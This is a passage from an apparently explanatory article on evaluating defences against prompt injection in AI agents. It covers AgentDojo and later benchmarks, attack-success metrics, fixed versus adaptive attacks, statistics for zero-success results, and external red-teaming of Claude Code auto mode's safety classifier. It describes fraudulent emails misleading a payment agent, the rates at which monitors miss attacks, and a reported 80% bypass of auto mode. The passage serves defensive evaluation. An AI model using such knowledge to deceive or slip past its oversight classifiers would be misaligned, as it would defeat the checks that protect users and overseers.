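The crane shows that some of the email got past the summary and reached the payment agent. A search for the code alone would miss this. MemoryDojo makes a similar distinction by classifying planted text as exact, transformed or fragmented. If each email had a different pair of markers, the firm could also tell which email the text came from.

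The last row doesn't rule out influence on the payment, since the email may have led the agent to pay without any of its words appearing in the call. Finding the crane in the agent's context doesn't prove that it affected anything either. The firm needs the paired test to find out whether it did.

### Attempted calls, executed calls and harm

Suppose that in 20 runs with the fraudulent email, the assistant proposes a payment to the criminal's account nine times. The firm's gate stops seven of these payments, and the simulated bank carries out the other two.

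| Measure | Result | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted calls | 9 of 20 (45%) | How easily the email misleads the model |
| Attempts the gate missed | 2 of 9 (22%) | How well the gate works |
| Executed calls | 2 of 20 (10%) | How well the whole system works |
| Actual harm | None | Nothing, because the bank was simulated |

In real use, the harm would also depend on the amounts and on whether the firm's bank could recover the money.

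Benchmarks differ in what they count as a successful attack. *Render Before Reading* (2026) notes that AgentDojo counts an attack as successful only if the agent achieves the attacker's goal with the required arguments. If the agent tries to pay the attacker but enters the wrong account, the attack counts as a failure. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) found in *Indirect Prompt Injections* that the Agent Security Bench counts any call to an attacker's tool as a success, even if the tool does something harmless.

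The success rate also depends on whether each wording of an attack is counted separately. *Render Before Reading* tries seven wordings of each attack and counts the attack as successful if any of them works. If each wording worked 10% of the time, independently of the others, the reported rate would be 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52%.

An agent whose call is blocked may try another route, so Ahad and colleagues let 14 tasks run to the end, with and without the AttriGuard defence. When outside text conflicted with the user's request, the unauthorised result occurred in 24.3% of runs without the defence and 2.9% with it.

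### What AgentDojo tests

Much of the testing in this field goes back to *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that combined 97 ordinary tasks with attackers' goals to make 629 security cases. Later versions have 949. After each run, ordinary code inspects the simulated environment, for example to see whether money has moved. The researchers avoided using a model as judge because an attack that misled the agent might also mislead the judge.

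AgentDojo reports three rates:

- **Benign utility:** the share of ordinary tasks completed when there is no attack.
- **Utility under attack:** the share of security cases in which the agent completes the user's task without harmful side effects.
- **Targeted attack success rate:** the share of security cases in which the agent achieves the attacker's goal.

These rates don't capture every way low-tier text can affect a high-tier action. AgentDojo starts each task with a fresh context, and Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't cover planted instructions that take effect in a later task. *Bad Memory* (2026) adds that AgentDojo offers no method for measuring effects that persist across sessions. This gap was common in the 25 benchmark papers examined by *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025), of which 14 tested tool results, only one tested persistent memory, and none tested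 messages between agents.

Later benchmarks fill some of the gaps. MemoryDojo follows planted text through memory, and STAC and AgentLAB test harm that builds up over several steps. *agentdojo inspect*, a US government extension of AgentDojo, added attacks that run code in a terminal and attacks that steal data in bulk. The bulk data theft attacks are now part of AgentDojo itself.

Tasks in AgentDyn, by Li and colleagues, average 7.1 steps, compared with 3.5 in AgentDojo. AgentDojo also contains few of the helpful outside instructions found in AgentDyn, so a defence tested on AgentDojo can discard every outside instruction and lose little useful work. On AgentDyn, some filters of this kind reduced the share of completed tasks to nearly zero.

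Bhagwatkar and colleagues also found software bugs and weak attacks in existing benchmarks. They tested a simple defence in which a model removes suspicious text from each tool result before the agent reads it. No attack on AgentDojo succeeded against it, which they took as a reason to build harder tests.

### Useful work and blocked actions

An agent that refuses every request would have an attack success rate of zero. For this reason, a security result means little without the amount of useful work the agent completed. Bhagwatkar and colleagues' results for GPT-4o on AgentDojo show how much this can vary:

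| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 50.0% | 57.7% |
| Injection detector | 41.5% | 21.1% | 8.0% |
| Limiting the agent to tools the task needs | 73.1% | 56.3% | 6.8% |
| Removing suspicious text | 74.1% | 69.2% | 0.0% |

The detector and the tool limit stopped similar shares of attacks, but the detector halved the number of ordinary tasks the agent could complete.

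Testers should also report how many harmless actions a gate blocks. Even when an agent completes a task, the gate may have blocked it several times, and the agent may have worked around the blocks or needed a person to resolve them. In Ahad and colleagues' matched cases, AttriGuard blocked 36.3% of unauthorised actions and 47.1% of authorised ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The first figure alone would not show that the gate was failing to distinguish unauthorised actions from authorised ones. These cases deliberately made authorised actions depend on outside information, so the rates may be very different in ordinary work.

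Restrictions can also cost money. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar et al., 2026) tested 12 coding agents on 89 tasks with no attacker, first with few restrictions and then with strict limits on network access, files and privileges. Under the strict limits, all 12 completed fewer tasks and cost more per task. Claude Sonnet 5's completion rate fell the most, by 18.3 percentage points, while its cost rose by 21.4%. Grok 4.5's completion rate fell by only 7.1 points, but its cost rose by 167.3%. Seven of the tasks were impossible under the strict limits, so failing them is not evidence about the agents' abilities.

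### Fixed and adaptive attacks

A fixed test uses the same attacks against every defence. This makes it easy to run and repeat, but developers can tune a defence until it stops those attacks but few others. An adaptive attacker studies the defence and revises its attacks based on their results. Debenedetti and colleagues intended AgentDojo to include adaptive attacks from the start, but many later studies used only its standard attacks.

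*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) showed how misleading fixed tests can be. The researchers, several of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but automated searches adapted to each defence raised the rate above 90% for most of them. For two defences that rely on extra instructions to the model, the rate rose from as low as 1% on AgentDojo's fixed attacks to over 95%. The researchers also held a contest with more than 500 human participants, who collectively succeeded in every scenario.

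Some newer defences hold up better. In He and colleagues' tests, no fixed attack succeeded against AttriGuard, and adaptive attacks succeeded 6.6% of the time with Gemini 2.5. In the same adaptive testing, attacks succeeded 29.5% to 82.0% of the time against other defences that had done well against fixed attacks. But He and colleagues designed both AttriGuard and the test, and another team might find stronger attacks.

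Transferred attacks, which an attacker develops against one agent and reuses against another, fall between these extremes. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (November 2026) includes a transfer attacker, which gets no feedback from the target, and an adaptive attacker, which can query the defended agent for up to ten rounds. A low success rate for transferred attacks does not show that new attacks would also fail.

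### No successes in 720 attempts

This distinction matters for the most striking result on Claude Code's auto mode. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside company, to test the July 2026 version with 72 prompt-injection scenarios that Anthropic hadn't seen. Trajectory Labs ran each scenario ten times. An attack succeeded if it led to an irreversible action that could harm the user, such as sending out private data or committing financial fraud. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the comparable mode of its Codex agent.

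Zero successes don't prove that the true rate is zero. If every attempt has the same probability *p* of success and all *n* attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no successes is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| What counts as an independent trial | *n* | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Each run | 720 | 0.4% |
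| Each scenario | 72 | 4.1% |

The lower figure is too optimistic, because the ten runs of each scenario share the same planted text, task and goal. A model that detects the trick in one run will probably detect it in the others. In the extreme case, where all ten runs have the same result, the other nine add no information and the test has only 72 independent trials.

The truth probably lies in between. If ρ is the correlation between runs of the same scenario, a common approximation for the effective number of trials is

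720 / (1 + 9ρ)

With ρ = 0.5, this gives about 131 trials and an upper bound of about 2.3%. But ρ can't be estimated from a test with no successes, so 4.1% is the safer figure. Ahad and colleagues similarly treat their 96 conditions as 24 independent cases. For the same reason, the building firm's 20 runs with one email are weak evidence of how the assistant would respond to other emails.

Results from small tests are even less certain. A limited adaptive test of PACE had no successes against 30 targets, which gives an upper bound of about 9.5% on the success rate if the targets are independent.

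Even the 4.1% applies only to attacks like those in the 72 scenarios. Trajectory Labs had optimised those attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, not against any of the models in the results. The test also provides little evidence about auto mode itself. Without permission checks, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so the classifier had almost nothing to stop.

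Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier more directly by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. Its *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) calls the project a pilot for developing a way to test such monitors. Apollo showed Anthropic some of the successful attacks, and Anthropic improved the classifier. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. It caught about half of the attacks that the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

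Across the shared and unseen attacks combined, the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. This is compatible with Trajectory Labs' result of zero, because Apollo measured how often the classifier missed an attack already under way, while Trajectory Labs measured how often the whole agent did harm. The 7% includes attacks that Anthropic had used to improve the classifier, so the rate for unseen attacks alone could be higher. Apollo also designed its attacks to find weaknesses, and Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate in ordinary use.

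When Anthropic published these results in August 2026, Willison responded that he would like more independent confirmation and still wanted to find ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. Later that month, in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, Willison (2026) reported that an independent security researcher had found an attack that, by the researcher's account, got past auto mode 80% of the time.
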